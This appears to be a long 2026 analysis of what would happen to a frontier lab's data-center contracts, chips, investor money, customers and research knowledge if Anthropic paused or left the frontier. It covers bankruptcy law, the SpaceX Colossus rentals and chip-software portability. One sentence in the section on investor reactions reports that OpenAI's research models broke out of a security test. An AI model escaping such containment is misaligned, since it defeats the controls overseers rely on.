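A lab that gave up the frontier might lose so many customers that it couldn't pay for its data centers. In a Chapter 11 bankruptcy, the usual kind for a large American company that wants to keep operating, the managers normally stay in charge under a court's supervision. An automatic stay stops creditors from collecting old debts or taking back leased equipment without the court's permission. In most cases, suppliers can't cancel a contract just because the customer has gone bankrupt.

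Section 365 of the Bankruptcy Code then lets the company decide which of its unfinished contracts to keep. To keep a contract, it must make up missed payments and show that it will be able to pay in future. It can then transfer the contract to a buyer who gives similar assurance of future performance, usually even if the contract forbids transfers. An exception covers contracts that other law treats as personal to the customer, and courts have applied it to many patent and copyright licenses. Cloud contracts often include licensed software, so a supplier that disliked the buyer might try to use this exception to block the transfer.

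A company in bankruptcy can reject a contract it doesn't want, which the law treats as a breach. The supplier gets its capacity back and can claim damages, but it has to share the remaining money with other unsecured creditors. The law caps a landlord's claim for future rent on a building but has no similar cap for cloud computing. If Anthropic rejected the Google contract early, Google could file a very large claim, minus what the court thought Google could earn from the chips.

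A bankrupt lab loses most of its power to choose who gets its compute. A contract at below-market prices is valuable, so creditors will press the company to sell it to the highest bidder, which may well be another frontier lab. Even a lab that closed because it feared racing could end up selling its capacity to the competitor that worried it most.

The timing is hard to predict. For most contracts, a company in Chapter 11 can wait to decide whether to keep them until the court confirms its reorganization plan, which may take a year or more, although a supplier can ask the court for an earlier deadline. For leases of buildings, the limit is 120 days, which the court can extend by 90. Equipment lessors can generally insist on current rent after the first 60 days, which makes it costly to hold on to unused chips. Sales can go through quickly when the business would otherwise lose its value.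 After Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy in September 2008, a court approved the sale of its main American brokerage business within a week. Chips don't lose value that fast, but they are worth less every month as better ones come out. A few months is plausible for contracts that a rival wants to buy, but it could easily take more than a year if lenders, landlords and suppliers all claim the same racks.

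### Capacity that doesn't exist yet

The earlier estimate that a lab might leave millions of H100-equivalents of growth to others in a single year assumed that the lab could stop expanding. Anthropic's contracts make this hard to do quickly. On November 2, the company expected to pay $69.8 billion over the following twelve months, and only about $4.3 billion of that was conditional or terminable. If Anthropic paused today and kept paying, new machines would keep arriving, and its compute could grow considerably unless it ended the SpaceXAI rental or made deals with its other suppliers.

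If Anthropic stopped paying, some of the planned capacity might never be built. AI XPV's lenders release their money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, with about $24 billion to be released by summer 2027, so a default partway through could leave later racks without funding. Smaller suppliers are more exposed. The cloud company Nscale, for example, has promised only its "best efforts" to finance its part of Anthropic's capacity. Anthropic warns that some of its suppliers depend on outside lenders or guarantees and could deliver late or not at all if they lost this support. A supplier that borrowed against Anthropic's promise would need another customer whom lenders trusted as much.

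How hard it would be to find a new tenant for a departing lab's data centers depends on the credit market, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. In August, Epoch AI thought financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. In late October, Elon Musk, whose company rents chips to Anthropic, wrote that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies that depend on AI data centers for their revenue. A day later, four financial firms announced $63 billion to buy chips and networking equipment for Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027 (Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion Financing* (2026)). Broadcom is backing the equipment's value up to the amount of the senior debt. Projects with a backer of that size could probably find a new tenant more easily than those backed only by Anthropic's promise.

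Broadcom and its partners describe the AI XPV deal as the first of a series that could support more than 20 gigawatts for frontier labs, including OpenAI, through 2028. Chips that Anthropic no longer wanted could go to one of those projects instead. But if the chips hadn't been built yet, a rival would only take over Anthropic's place in the queue and would still have to wait until 2027 or later to get them.

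## How soon a rival can put the freed chips to work

A rival that gains the legal right to use a departing lab's chips still has to get its own work running on them. In 2026 Anthropic took about two months to do this with a few hundred thousand of SpaceX's chips. A rival taking over Anthropic's capacity might need longer, because much of that capacity is made up of chips that few other labs use.

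### From handover to first job

The operator has to clear the machines of the departing lab's data, which includes model weights (the billions of numbers that make up a trained model), training data and customers' conversations. If the lab encrypted its disks, destroying the keys makes all of this unreadable within seconds. The operator then reinstalls the operating system and the firmware (the low-level software inside each component), because malicious code in the firmware could survive an ordinary wipe. It can do this on thousands of machines at once, so the job takes days or perhaps a couple of weeks.

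The new user also has to protect its models from the building's owner, who may be a competitor. Agreeing on who may enter the site and who holds the encryption keys could easily take longer than the wiping.

A rival can copy its files to the freed chips quickly. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under three minutes. Ten petabytes of training data would take a little over two days at 400 gigabits per second.

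Testing is slower. In a large training run, thousands of chips each work on a share of the data and then combine their results before any can continue, so one slow chip or faulty cable holds up the rest. Engineers run each machine at full load to find weak parts, then test the network between larger and larger groups of machines. Even a good cluster fails often. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a job on 220,000 chips would stop about every 14 minutes. Labs handle this with software that saves progress and restarts jobs automatically, and any serious rival already has it. A rival that takes over a data center in working order can also skip some of the testing, especially if the operator passes on its repair records.

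The last step is to decide which jobs run at the new site. Serving customers is the easiest, because a small group of machines can answer a request without help from the rest. Most experiments also fit inside one building. Spreading a training run over several sites is much harder. A signal takes about 80 microseconds to travel ten miles of optical fiber, while chips in the same rack can reach one another in a few microseconds. The extra delay hardly matters if the sites combine results once every few seconds, but it severely slows the run if they must do so thousands of times a second. Connections between sites also carry much less data than those inside a building.

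### Moving software between chips

Researchers mostly write their models in PyTorch or JAX, software frameworks that let them describe a calculation without specifying the chip. A compiler then translates the description into instructions for the chip, so much of a lab's research code can move between chip types with modest changes.

The parts that make a frontier model fast are harder to move between kinds of chips. Engineers write short programs called kernels that control how data moves between a particular chip's memory and its arithmetic units. They also decide how to divide a model among chips, which depends on how much memory each chip has and how the chips connect. Nvidia's chips connect through switches, so any chip in a group can reach any other directly. Google's TPUs form a grid in which each chip connects to its neighbors. A division that works well on one kind of chip can leave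 the other waiting for data.

| Chip | Usual software | What a newcomer has to rewrite | Rivals that already use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPU | CUDA, under PyTorch or JAX | Kernels written for other chips; a lab with Nvidia code mainly retunes it for each new generation | OpenAI, Meta, SpaceX |
| Google TPU | The XLA compiler, often under JAX | GPU kernels and the division of the model among chips | Google DeepMind |
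| Amazon Trainium | Amazon's Neuron compiler and kernel language, under PyTorch or JAX | GPU or TPU kernels, the division among chips, and any operation Neuron handles badly | Amazon; OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to use about two gigawatts |

A lab's software framework affects how easily it can switch chips. xAI said in 2023 that it had built its training software on JAX, so its research code should be easier to move to TPUs than code written in PyTorch for Nvidia chips. xAI would still need to replace its GPU kernels.

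A rival would also have to use Trainium chips where they are, with Amazon's network and tools, because their performance depends partly on the data centers that house them. Semafor reported in 2025 that a single Trainium2 chip was less powerful than Nvidia's latest, and that Amazon hoped to make up for this by designing entire data centers around it.

Converge Digest notes that Anthropic, unlike many of its peers, uses several kinds of chip at the same time. Forlini reports that the software layer Anthropic spent years building for this also helps it keep costs down and depend less on any one supplier. A rival could write software for just the one chip it was taking over and run only a few kinds of job on it, without copying the whole layer. A single move would therefore take less than several years, but the time Anthropic needed suggests that the work is hard even for a company with plenty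 of money.

Code can run on a new chip and still give wrong answers. In August 2025 a change to Anthropic's software exposed a bug in the TPU compiler, and some Claude models occasionally dropped the most probable next word. Anthropic took more than a week to roll the change back, even though it had long experience with TPUs. A similar error during training could waste far more computing than one that occurs while serving customers, because the damage builds up in the model. AI coding agents probably shorten the work of rewriting kernels for a new chip, because a kernel is a small program whose speed and output a computer can check. They help less with errors that appear only when thousands of chips run together.

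These differences matter because Trainium makes up much of Anthropic's capacity. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic said it was using more than one million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude. Each has about two-thirds of an H100's rated peak speed, so a million are equivalent to roughly 670,000 H100s. At the end of 2025, the Trainium2 chips at the Indiana campus alone came to about 42% of Epoch AI's median estimate of the company's total capacity. So if Anthropic shut down, its largest block of identical chips might be a type that Meta and Google DeepMind don't use.

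Amazon could get around this by moving some of its own work from Nvidia GPUs to the freed Trainium chips and renting the GPUs to rivals. Rivals could then use familiar chips without rewriting their code, but Amazon would have to rewrite its own. Amazon could move only the work it controls, because cloud customers who rent Nvidia chips usually want those chips.

### The Colossus rentals

In May 2026 a frontier lab handed a large, working data center to a competitor. SpaceX had bought xAI, the lab that makes the Grok models, in February. The purchase included Colossus, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, and the newer Colossus II, which has buildings in Memphis and in Southaven, Mississippi. Together they provided about one gigawatt, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, its amended share-offering document. xAI had opened the first part of Colossus in 122 days by using the shell of an old factory,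 while SpaceX put the industry benchmark for a new 100-megawatt site at about two years.

On May 6 Anthropic announced that it would use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Two weeks later SpaceX disclosed in a filing, quoted by Willison (2026), that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while it took over the capacity in stages. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports the total as nearly $45 billion.

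The deal had grown by the time SpaceX issued its final prospectus on June 12, which describes about 325,000 GPUs across both sites (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). According to a revised filing quoted in *SpaceX* (robonomics), the rental also included ordinary processors, storage and networking, so Anthropic was taking over complete systems.

Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, said the company would add capacity at Colossus II throughout June. Most of the computing was for serving Claude subscribers, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. On June 8, Alderson (2026) wrote in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* that the new capacity had let Anthropic lift its limits on subscribers' use at busy times. So at least some of the chips were doing useful work within about a month of the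 announcement. The full fee was due from July, eight weeks after the announcement. The negotiations before May 6 presumably took some time too, so the whole process probably took a little longer than eight weeks.

The companies made the deal harder to exit as it grew. According to SpaceX's May filing, either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice, and the June prospectus added that this right began only after the first three months. Musk described the arrangement as a 180-day lease and said that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. By October the companies had amended the agreements, and Anthropic was committed to spending up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029.

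| Rental from SpaceX | Full monthly fee | When the full fee begins | When either side can first give 90 days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June terms | $1.25 billion | July 2026 | About August 2026 |
| Anthropic, October terms | About $3.1 billion | December 2026, when Anthropic expects the last capacity | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for another |
| Google | $920 million | October 2026 | After December 31, 2026 |

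If Anthropic decided in December 2026 to give up this capacity, it could leave one agreement by early April and the other by the end of May, or sooner if SpaceX agreed. SpaceX could also give notice and take the chips back for Grok, even if Anthropic wanted to keep them.

The expansion was slower than the original transfer. SpaceX's third-quarter accounts show about $1.68 billion a month from a single customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic. That is more than the June rate but only a little over half of the December rate of $3.1 billion. If Anthropic paid the same price per GPU throughout, the December rate would cover about 800,000 GPUs. If it paid Google's higher price for the additional ones, the total would be closer to 550,000. Either way, Anthropic was due to gain at least 200,000 more GPUs between June and December. SpaceX was still expanding Colossus II, so some of that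 time was probably spent installing chips, and a rival taking over a finished site wouldn't have to wait for that.

Google agreed in early June to rent about 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX. Its price is roughly $8,400 per GPU per month, against $3,800 under Anthropic's June terms. Alderson suspects that Google was getting newer chips. Cape Fear Advisors reports in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* that Google had to pay only if SpaceX delivered by September 30, could cancel or take fewer GPUs until then, and had a lower fee through September. SpaceX therefore had almost four months to deliver about a third as many GPUs as Anthropic had rented by June.

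Reflection AI, a smaller AI company, soon followed, agreeing to pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029 (Constantin, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*, June 23, 2026).

### Why SpaceX could spare the site

SpaceX told investors it was making money from "unused compute capacity", which was unused partly because SpaceX had struggled to train Grok on it. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that engineers ran into delays connecting Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than ten miles away. Colossus 1 had an aging network and several generations of Nvidia chips, while the newer campuses used only the Blackwell generation.

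Mixing chip generations in a single training run is wasteful. Suppose half the chips are H100s and half are Blackwell chips 2.5 times as fast. If each chip gets an equal share of the work, the fast chips finish early and sit idle, so the group runs at only 57% of its combined speed (2 ÷ 3.5). Engineers can give the faster chips more work, but then they also have to balance memory and communication, and rebalance when the model changes.

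A company serving customers can avoid most of this by running separate copies of a model on each generation of chips. That is probably why a site that disappointed SpaceX was worth so much to Anthropic. The two companies also differed in demand. Alderson thinks Grok had fewer users than xAI had planned for, which would have left chips idle even if the network worked well.

The rental is therefore better evidence of how fast a lab can expand its service than of how fast it can start a large training run. But a rival that received Anthropic's chips could move customers onto them and use its older, familiar chips for research, so its research might speed up before it ran any experiments on the new ones. SpaceX divided its chips the other way, renting out Colossus 1 and training Grok 5 at Colossus II.

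### How far the case applies

SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in a June 1 letter that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or go to SpaceX's own models. SpaceX had a reason to sound confident, because the commission had asked why it hadn't filed the Anthropic agreements and it was arguing that its business didn't depend on them. Still, Google and Reflection both signed up within weeks, which makes the claim believable for mid-2026. Demand was still high in November, when Musk said that Anthropic wanted another ten gigawatts from SpaceX (Seyfferth, *Musk*, 2026).

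The Colossus deal shows that a few hundred thousand GPUs can change hands between competing labs in weeks, but almost everything about the deal made it quick. SpaceX owned the machines and was eager to rent them, so Anthropic didn't have to satisfy a chain of lenders and landlords. The chips were Nvidia's, which every major cloud company offers, and customers were waiting for them. Anthropic was also unusually well prepared, since it already ran its models on several clouds and kinds of chip. A lab used only to Nvidia chips would have found Colossus just as easy to use, but would struggle more than Anthropic with Amazon's Trainium chips.

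SpaceX's trouble with Colossus 1 is the closest contrasting case. The chips were running and SpaceX had a frontier lab, but it still couldn't use them well for the work it cared about most. A rival that wanted one giant training cluster might have the same trouble with Anthropic's capacity, which is spread across sites with different chips.

A shortage of powered buildings can also leave chips idle. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company had chips it couldn't plug in for this reason. A rival that bought a lab's chips without the data center could face the same wait. A handover at a finished site can also fail if the site loses power. A lawsuit in July 2026 sought a court order to shut down the gas turbines that supply Colossus II, on the grounds that SpaceX lacked permits for them. The Chinese outlet 钛媒体 said in *SpaceX旗下Colossus数据中心遭关停令，450亿美元协议面临风险*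 that this could endanger part of Anthropic's contract.

*MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2025 that, by some local estimates, up to 80% of China's newly built AI computing capacity was unused. Many of the data centers were in remote regions, where power was cheap but users were far away. Inexperienced operators had built them for training just as demand was moving toward inference. Good AI chips were scarce in China at the time, so scarcity alone doesn't guarantee that somebody will use every chip.

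### Rough start-up times

The ranges below are judgments. They run from the day the rival gets access to a finished, powered site and assume the site's owner cooperates. Evidence from Colossus directly supports only the first figure, for serving customers on Nvidia chips.

| What the rival takes over | Serving customers | Experiments | A large training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips of a type it already uses | 2–8 weeks | 1–3 months | 2–4 months, if the network suits it |
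| TPUs or Trainium, when it is new to them | 2–4 months | 3–6 months | 6–12 months |

The experiments column matters most for research, since experiments use many more chips than final training runs. But a rival new to the chips could move some of its customers onto them after two to four months and run more experiments on its old ones, which would give its research extra compute before its experiments work on the new chips.

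A rival can also shorten the wait by starting early. It can rent a few TPUs or Trainium chips from Google or Amazon and rewrite its software while the lawyers are still negotiating. The total wait is then roughly:

time until use = the longer of (legal transfer, software rewriting) + testing at the site

If the legal transfer takes three months, rewriting the software four and testing it one, a rival that does the rewriting during the transfer can start after five months. Doing the steps in sequence would take eight. If a slow bankruptcy delayed the transfer, the software could be ready long before the chips, and the type of chip would make little difference to the start date.

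## Whether investors' money and customers' spending move to rivals

A rival that takes over a departing lab's chips also has to pay for them. Some of the money could come from the lab's former customers and from investors who would otherwise have backed the lab. But much of the money associated with a lab like Anthropic can't move to a rival.

### Four sums of money

A rival can't rent chips with money the lab has already spent, though it might benefit from the knowledge that money paid for. Anthropic, for example, had operating expenses of $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

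A departing lab keeps the cash it has not spent. At the end of September, Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, or $146.6 billion with an available credit line. In November it received $91.6 billion from its public share offering and $26.0 billion from a private sale to seven companies, mostly its suppliers, according to Anthropic (2026). Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts the total from the two sales at about $117 billion after fees. Anthropic therefore has close to $250 billion, minus whatever it has spent since September. That would cover the payments due in the year after September more than three times over, so Anthropic could keep its chips for much longer if it withdrew now than if it had withdrawn before the offering.

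After setting aside enough to pay its creditors, the lab could return its remaining cash to shareholders, who might invest it in other AI companies. A rival could also buy the whole lab. If the rival paid in cash, it would gain little money overall, because the price would include the value of the lab's own cash. If it paid with its own shares, it would gain the lab's cash without spending any of its own.

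Investors can more easily redirect money they haven't yet invested. After the November sale, Google had up to $10 billion left to invest in Anthropic under an earlier agreement, and the chipmaker AMD had up to $2.5 billion. Amazon still had $15.0 billion available for Anthropic in July, according to a filing cited in *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Rijo reports that Google's funding depends on revenue targets and Amazon's on computing capacity. If Anthropic stopped growing, it might miss those targets, and Google and Amazon could spend the money on their own AI work.

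If Anthropic stayed, investors might also buy new shares in it that nobody has yet promised to buy. How much investor money could go to rivals instead depends heavily on when Anthropic withdraws. If it had withdrawn in October, some of the money it raised in November could have gone to other labs, but Anthropic now has that money.

Trading existing shares doesn't free up money overall. An investor who sells $1 billion of Anthropic stock to invest in OpenAI needs a buyer with $1 billion, who then can't put that money into OpenAI. If Anthropic's share price halves, its owners are poorer, but its rivals don't receive what they lost.

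### How fast customers can leave

Customers' spending can move to rivals faster than investors' money. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many of its contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn reports. In June customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than two months of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic is trying to move large customers to multi-year contracts with fixed minimums.

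Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Claude (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). A company that buys Claude through one of these clouds can often switch to another lab's model there without finding a new supplier. It still has to test whether its software works as well with the new model, which might take an afternoon for a simple chatbot and months for a system that handles insurance claims.

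Customers have shown some willingness to move. In April 2026, frequent outages at Anthropic pushed some business customers to competitors, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026). When OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 100 OpenAI customers reportedly contacted Anthropic over one weekend. Altman returned within days, so we don't know how many would have left.

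A few large customers could also take a lot of revenue to rivals. About 250 customers had each paid Anthropic more than $10 million over the year to September, according to Rijo. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers it already had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. They weren't eager to leave, but most of their spending was so recent that many had probably not built Claude deeply into their operations.

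### What the revenue would pay for

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion comes to $68 billion a year. It spent about $9.9 billion on compute that quarter, or 58% of revenue. Suppose half its customers, measured by spending, move to rivals, pay the same prices, and use as much as before. If the rivals also spend 58% of the new revenue on compute:

extra compute spending = $68 billion × 0.5 × 0.58 ≈ $20 billion a year

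Part of that $20 billion would pay for serving the new customers. If serving took half, as Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI suggests, $10 billion would be left for research. Anthropic's own accounts suggest that more would be left. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research, which makes serving a fifth of the total. The $9.7 billion would fit better with the $5.6 billion total for the second quarter if it were the whole compute bill, and serving would then be a quarter. At that share, serving half of Anthropic's customers would cost about $5 billion a year and leave $15 billion for research.

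At the prices SpaceX charged in mid-2026, $10 billion to $15 billion a year would rent between 100,000 and 330,000 GPUs. Colossus 1 has about 220,000.

If serving customers takes only a quarter of Anthropic's chips, a shutdown could leave up to three-quarters for rivals' research, compared with half in the earlier estimate. But if the accounts record the cost of free users elsewhere, they may understate how many chips serving requires.

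The $20 billion estimate could be too high if some customers cut back or switch to cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It could be too low if rivals raise prices once they have one less competitor. Rivals might also borrow against the new revenue, as Anthropic did, and spend more on compute than the sales would cover.

Customers can move to rivals faster than rivals can add chips to serve them. If half of Anthropic's customers moved while Anthropic kept its data centers, rivals would have to serve them on chips they already had. At the end of 2025, this would have taken between 150,000 and 300,000 H100-equivalents, or 6% to 12% of the compute the other four leading developers had for research. Unless rivals turned customers away, their research would slow down until the new revenue had paid for more capacity.

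### A lab that keeps selling its old models

Customers would leave more slowly during a training pause because they could keep using Claude. Companies choosing a model for the first time would probably be the first to stop picking Claude. Existing customers with the hardest work, such as large programming projects, would leave when a rival's model did it noticeably better. A company that uses Claude to sort customer emails might stay for years if the old model does this well enough.

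If a lab gained no new customers and lost 5% of its remaining customer spending each month, its revenue would halve in a little over a year. At 10% a month, that would take under seven months. Nobody has measured the real rate for a frontier lab, and it would depend mostly on how quickly rivals improved.

腾讯科技's *“裁判”不想给阿莫迪吹暂停* argues that market share would shift quickly if one company delayed a release by three months and a competitor released its next model a week later. The article also cites estimates that OpenAI had about three times Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and that Anthropic overtook it in the second quarter of 2026. The market leader can therefore change within months. But Anthropic's retention figure suggests that much of its growth came from customers using Claude more rather than from customers abandoning OpenAI.

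A paused lab could lose customers more slowly by cutting prices. Serving customers cost Anthropic about 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, and a lab that had stopped training would no longer need sales to pay for new models. Rivals might have to match its prices on easier work, which would leave them less money for research. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts already reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. A paused lab could reduce its rivals' income more than a lab that shut down could, as long as the paused lab's models were good enough for a large share of customers.

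### The companies on several sides

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom each have more than one role at Anthropic, so its withdrawal would cost them money in one role and free up resources in another.

| Company | Its position at Anthropic | What it could redirect |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Owns about 14.6% of the shares, supplies Trainium chips and other computing, resells Claude | Promised funding, chips, and customers of its cloud |
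| Google | Owns about 13.4%, supplies TPUs, guarantees some data-center rents, resells Claude | Up to $10 billion of promised funding, TPUs for its Gemini models, and customers |
| Microsoft | Owns shares, supplies computing, resells Claude | Computing and customers, to OpenAI's models or its own |
| Broadcom | Owns about $1 billion of shares, supplies racks of TPUs, accepts notes as rent, backs much of the debt on them | Future chip deliveries and its backing for loans, to other labs |

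Most of the value of Amazon's stake in Anthropic, which appears to be the largest source of money for rivals, is unrealized gain. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) values the shares Amazon gets from its convertible notes at about $152.8 billion at the offering price. Amazon had invested about $13 billion in cash by June, according to *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026). Amazon would have trouble selling that many shares even in good times, and they would be worth much less if Anthropic withdrew.

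Broadcom's $42 billion of notes can't be redirected to a rival as cash either, because they only postpone Anthropic's rent. Broadcom could offer another lab similar terms, but only if it had chips to lease. None of the four companies could vote down a withdrawal, because their shares carry no vote on general matters.

### Whether more money would buy more compute

Extra money speeds up a rival only if the rival was short of money. Epoch AI tested this in its August 2026 study by tracing the loans behind Anthropic's data-center expansion. Anthropic had announced a $50 billion program in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. By August 2026 lenders had committed $34.5 billion for TPUs and about $15.2 billion for buildings at five sites, nearly the full $50 billion. They had arranged much of this before Anthropic's revenue took off in 2026, so they were willing to bet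 on future sales.

Most of the lenders relied on guarantees from Broadcom and Google. Investors lent only $4.5 billion of the TPU money without Broadcom's backing, at 8.5% interest compared with 5.75% on the largest backed portion. Some of that gap exists because the unbacked lenders are also last in line for repayment. Epoch AI bases its view that financing won't be the immediate limit on these loans. That view is convincing for a fast-growing lab whose suppliers will guarantee its debts, but less convincing for smaller companies. The Information called capital the primary bottleneck when it introduced a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, three cloud companies that borrow heavily to build data centers. It cited an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that one gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion. At that price, the $20 billion a year of redirected compute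 spending would take two and a half years to pay for a gigawatt.

Google and Meta can pay for much of their expansion with profits from their other businesses, so gaining Anthropic's lost revenue would help them least. OpenAI was still losing money in September, so an extra $10 billion a year would matter more to it. But if chip factories and power connections are already fully booked, much of the new money will only raise prices or take capacity from companies that don't build frontier models.

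### Whether an exit would frighten investors

The opposing argument is that a lab that quits over safety could scare investors away from the whole industry. They might expect stricter laws or large lawsuits, or conclude that even the people building AI no longer trust it. Companies worldwide now spend nearly $1 trillion a year on AI equipment and buildings, according to Epoch AI. A cut of just 2% would cancel the $20 billion that rivals might gain from Anthropic's customers, although only part of that trillion pays for frontier work.

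Safety warnings and short pauses didn't send money to rivals in 2026. Investors announced the $35 billion TPU deal on June 10, the same day Amodei renewed his call for governments to be able to block dangerous models, according to Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026). In July OpenAI suspended some of its work after its research models broke out of a security test, and delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, until late August, according to 腾讯科技's *谁能“叫停”Anthropic？*. In September Amodei asked AI companies, including his own, to slow down. Two months later investors paid $83 a share for Anthropic, above the $70 to $78 the company had first proposed.

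There was a limit to what investors would pay, though. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that the offering valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, below an earlier expectation of $2 trillion, and that OpenAI had reduced its own target to $1.25 trillion. Few people would pay $83 for a share in a lab they expected to leave the frontier, so investors presumably didn't believe that Anthropic would stop, and a real exit would surprise them much more than a warning.

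Investment continued after two earlier shocks in the technology industry because investors still expected the technology to pay off. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and Uber suspended its self-driving tests. About ten weeks later SoftBank agreed to invest $2.25 billion in Cruise, a competitor. In January 2025 Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day, after the Chinese lab DeepSeek showed how much it could do with relatively few chips. Within weeks the largest American technology companies had confirmed or raised their plans to spend on data centers.

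The telecom crash is the worrying precedent because suppliers were lending to their customers then too. Lucent, which made network equipment, had financed the phone company Winstar. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent refused to lend it more, and American telecom investment fell by about half between 2000 and 2003. Many phone companies had built more network than they could sell, so Winstar's failure was a symptom of the crash as well as a cause. But the case shows how a customer's failure can hurt a supplier that other customers rely on for credit.

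Broadcom could lose up to $29 billion on the TPU deal if Anthropic defaulted. Lenders would then look more closely at the next lab with a similar arrangement, probably OpenAI. If they only charged higher interest, the damage would be limited, because an extra 2.75 percentage points on $34.5 billion costs about $950 million a year. If they stopped lending, OpenAI might have to cancel data centers planned for 2028, while Google could keep building with its own money.

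A lab that paused but kept paying its bills would give lenders much less reason to panic, and Anthropic now has the cash to do that for several years. A sudden shutdown with defaults would frighten lenders most and put the most chips back on the market. Rivals might then get cheap compute in the first year but have trouble financing new data centers after that.

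## What knowledge disappears with the lab

Chips and money still exist after a lab withdraws, but some of its knowledge may be lost. If its files stay locked on a server and the people who understood them take other work, nobody can use that knowledge. Much of what the lab knew survives elsewhere, though, because several labs can know the same thing at once.

The lab's departure slows rivals down only if they lose spillovers, which are gains they would have had from the lab's discoveries without paying for the research. Suppose the lab had a training trick that it would have kept secret for years. If it leaves, it doesn't build the better model that the trick made possible, but its rivals work exactly as fast as before.

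### Five kinds of knowledge

When a lab withdraws, rivals keep the ideas that labs have published and those they can guess from a finished product. Google researchers, for example, described the Transformer in a 2017 paper. OpenAI's o1 models, first released in September 2024, didn't show users their full reasoning, but they showed that training a model to reason at length worked. A few months later DeepSeek released R1, which essentially replicated o1, according to Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025).

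Secret methods are in the lab's code and in the heads of the staff who wrote it. In March 2025 Amodei said "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*. He was asking the US government for help against spies, which gave him a reason to stress the secrets' value. But the figure is plausible, since a few lines that made a billion-dollar training run 10% cheaper would save that much. Training data is probably a bigger secret. In a February 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI's Anson Ho put OpenAI's and Anthropic's costs for data, including simulated tasks on which models practice, in the billions of dollars. Outside firms such as Surge AI supply some of this data. A rival could hire them too, but it wouldn't know which of the departing lab's orders had improved its models.

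A lab's records also show what didn't work, which outsiders rarely learn. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2,788,000 hours of chip time, worth about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. The policy analyst Gregory Allen pointed out in testimony to Congress that this covered only the final, successful run, not the hundreds of experiments before it. A competitor who reads DeepSeek's paper learns the method that worked but not everything the company tried and dropped. If one test in ten succeeds, a lab needs ten tests for each success on average. Records that let it skip half the failures would reduce that to five and a half. The departing lab's databases hold the full results, but its researchers remember the important ones and can take those lessons to their next employer.

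Running a very large training job is a skill that belongs to a team more than to any one person. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade once began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs because of a single obscure debugging setting. Every serious rival has engineers who deal with such faults. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that tuning software to hardware never ends, because each new chip and larger cluster brings new problems. Byrnes adds that the gains have a ceiling, because no chip can run at more than 100% of its rated speed. The departing lab's fixes would therefore go out of date fairly quickly, and would be most useful to a rival that took over the same machines.

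Some of the lab's research skill is also in its trained models. Claude found the debugging setting in about two hours rather than the usual two or three days. The lab holds these models and decides who may use them.

### Measuring better methods by the compute they save

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods and data, by the compute it saves. They pick a test score and compare how much training compute models needed to reach it in different years. A new method that reaches the same score with half the compute counts as a twofold gain, whether it changes the network, the training procedure or the data.

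Suppose the compute needed for a given score halves every eight months, and that in January the score takes 16,000 H100s running for three months. By September, a lab that has kept up needs only 8,000 of them for the same three months. A lab whose methods froze in January still needs 16,000, or twice as many. In general:

compute needed, relative to a lab that kept up = 2^(months frozen ÷ 8)

After sixteen months the frozen lab needs four times as much, and after two years eight times. A departing lab's rivals would do much better than this, because they would keep improving their own methods.

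### The dispute over where the gains come from

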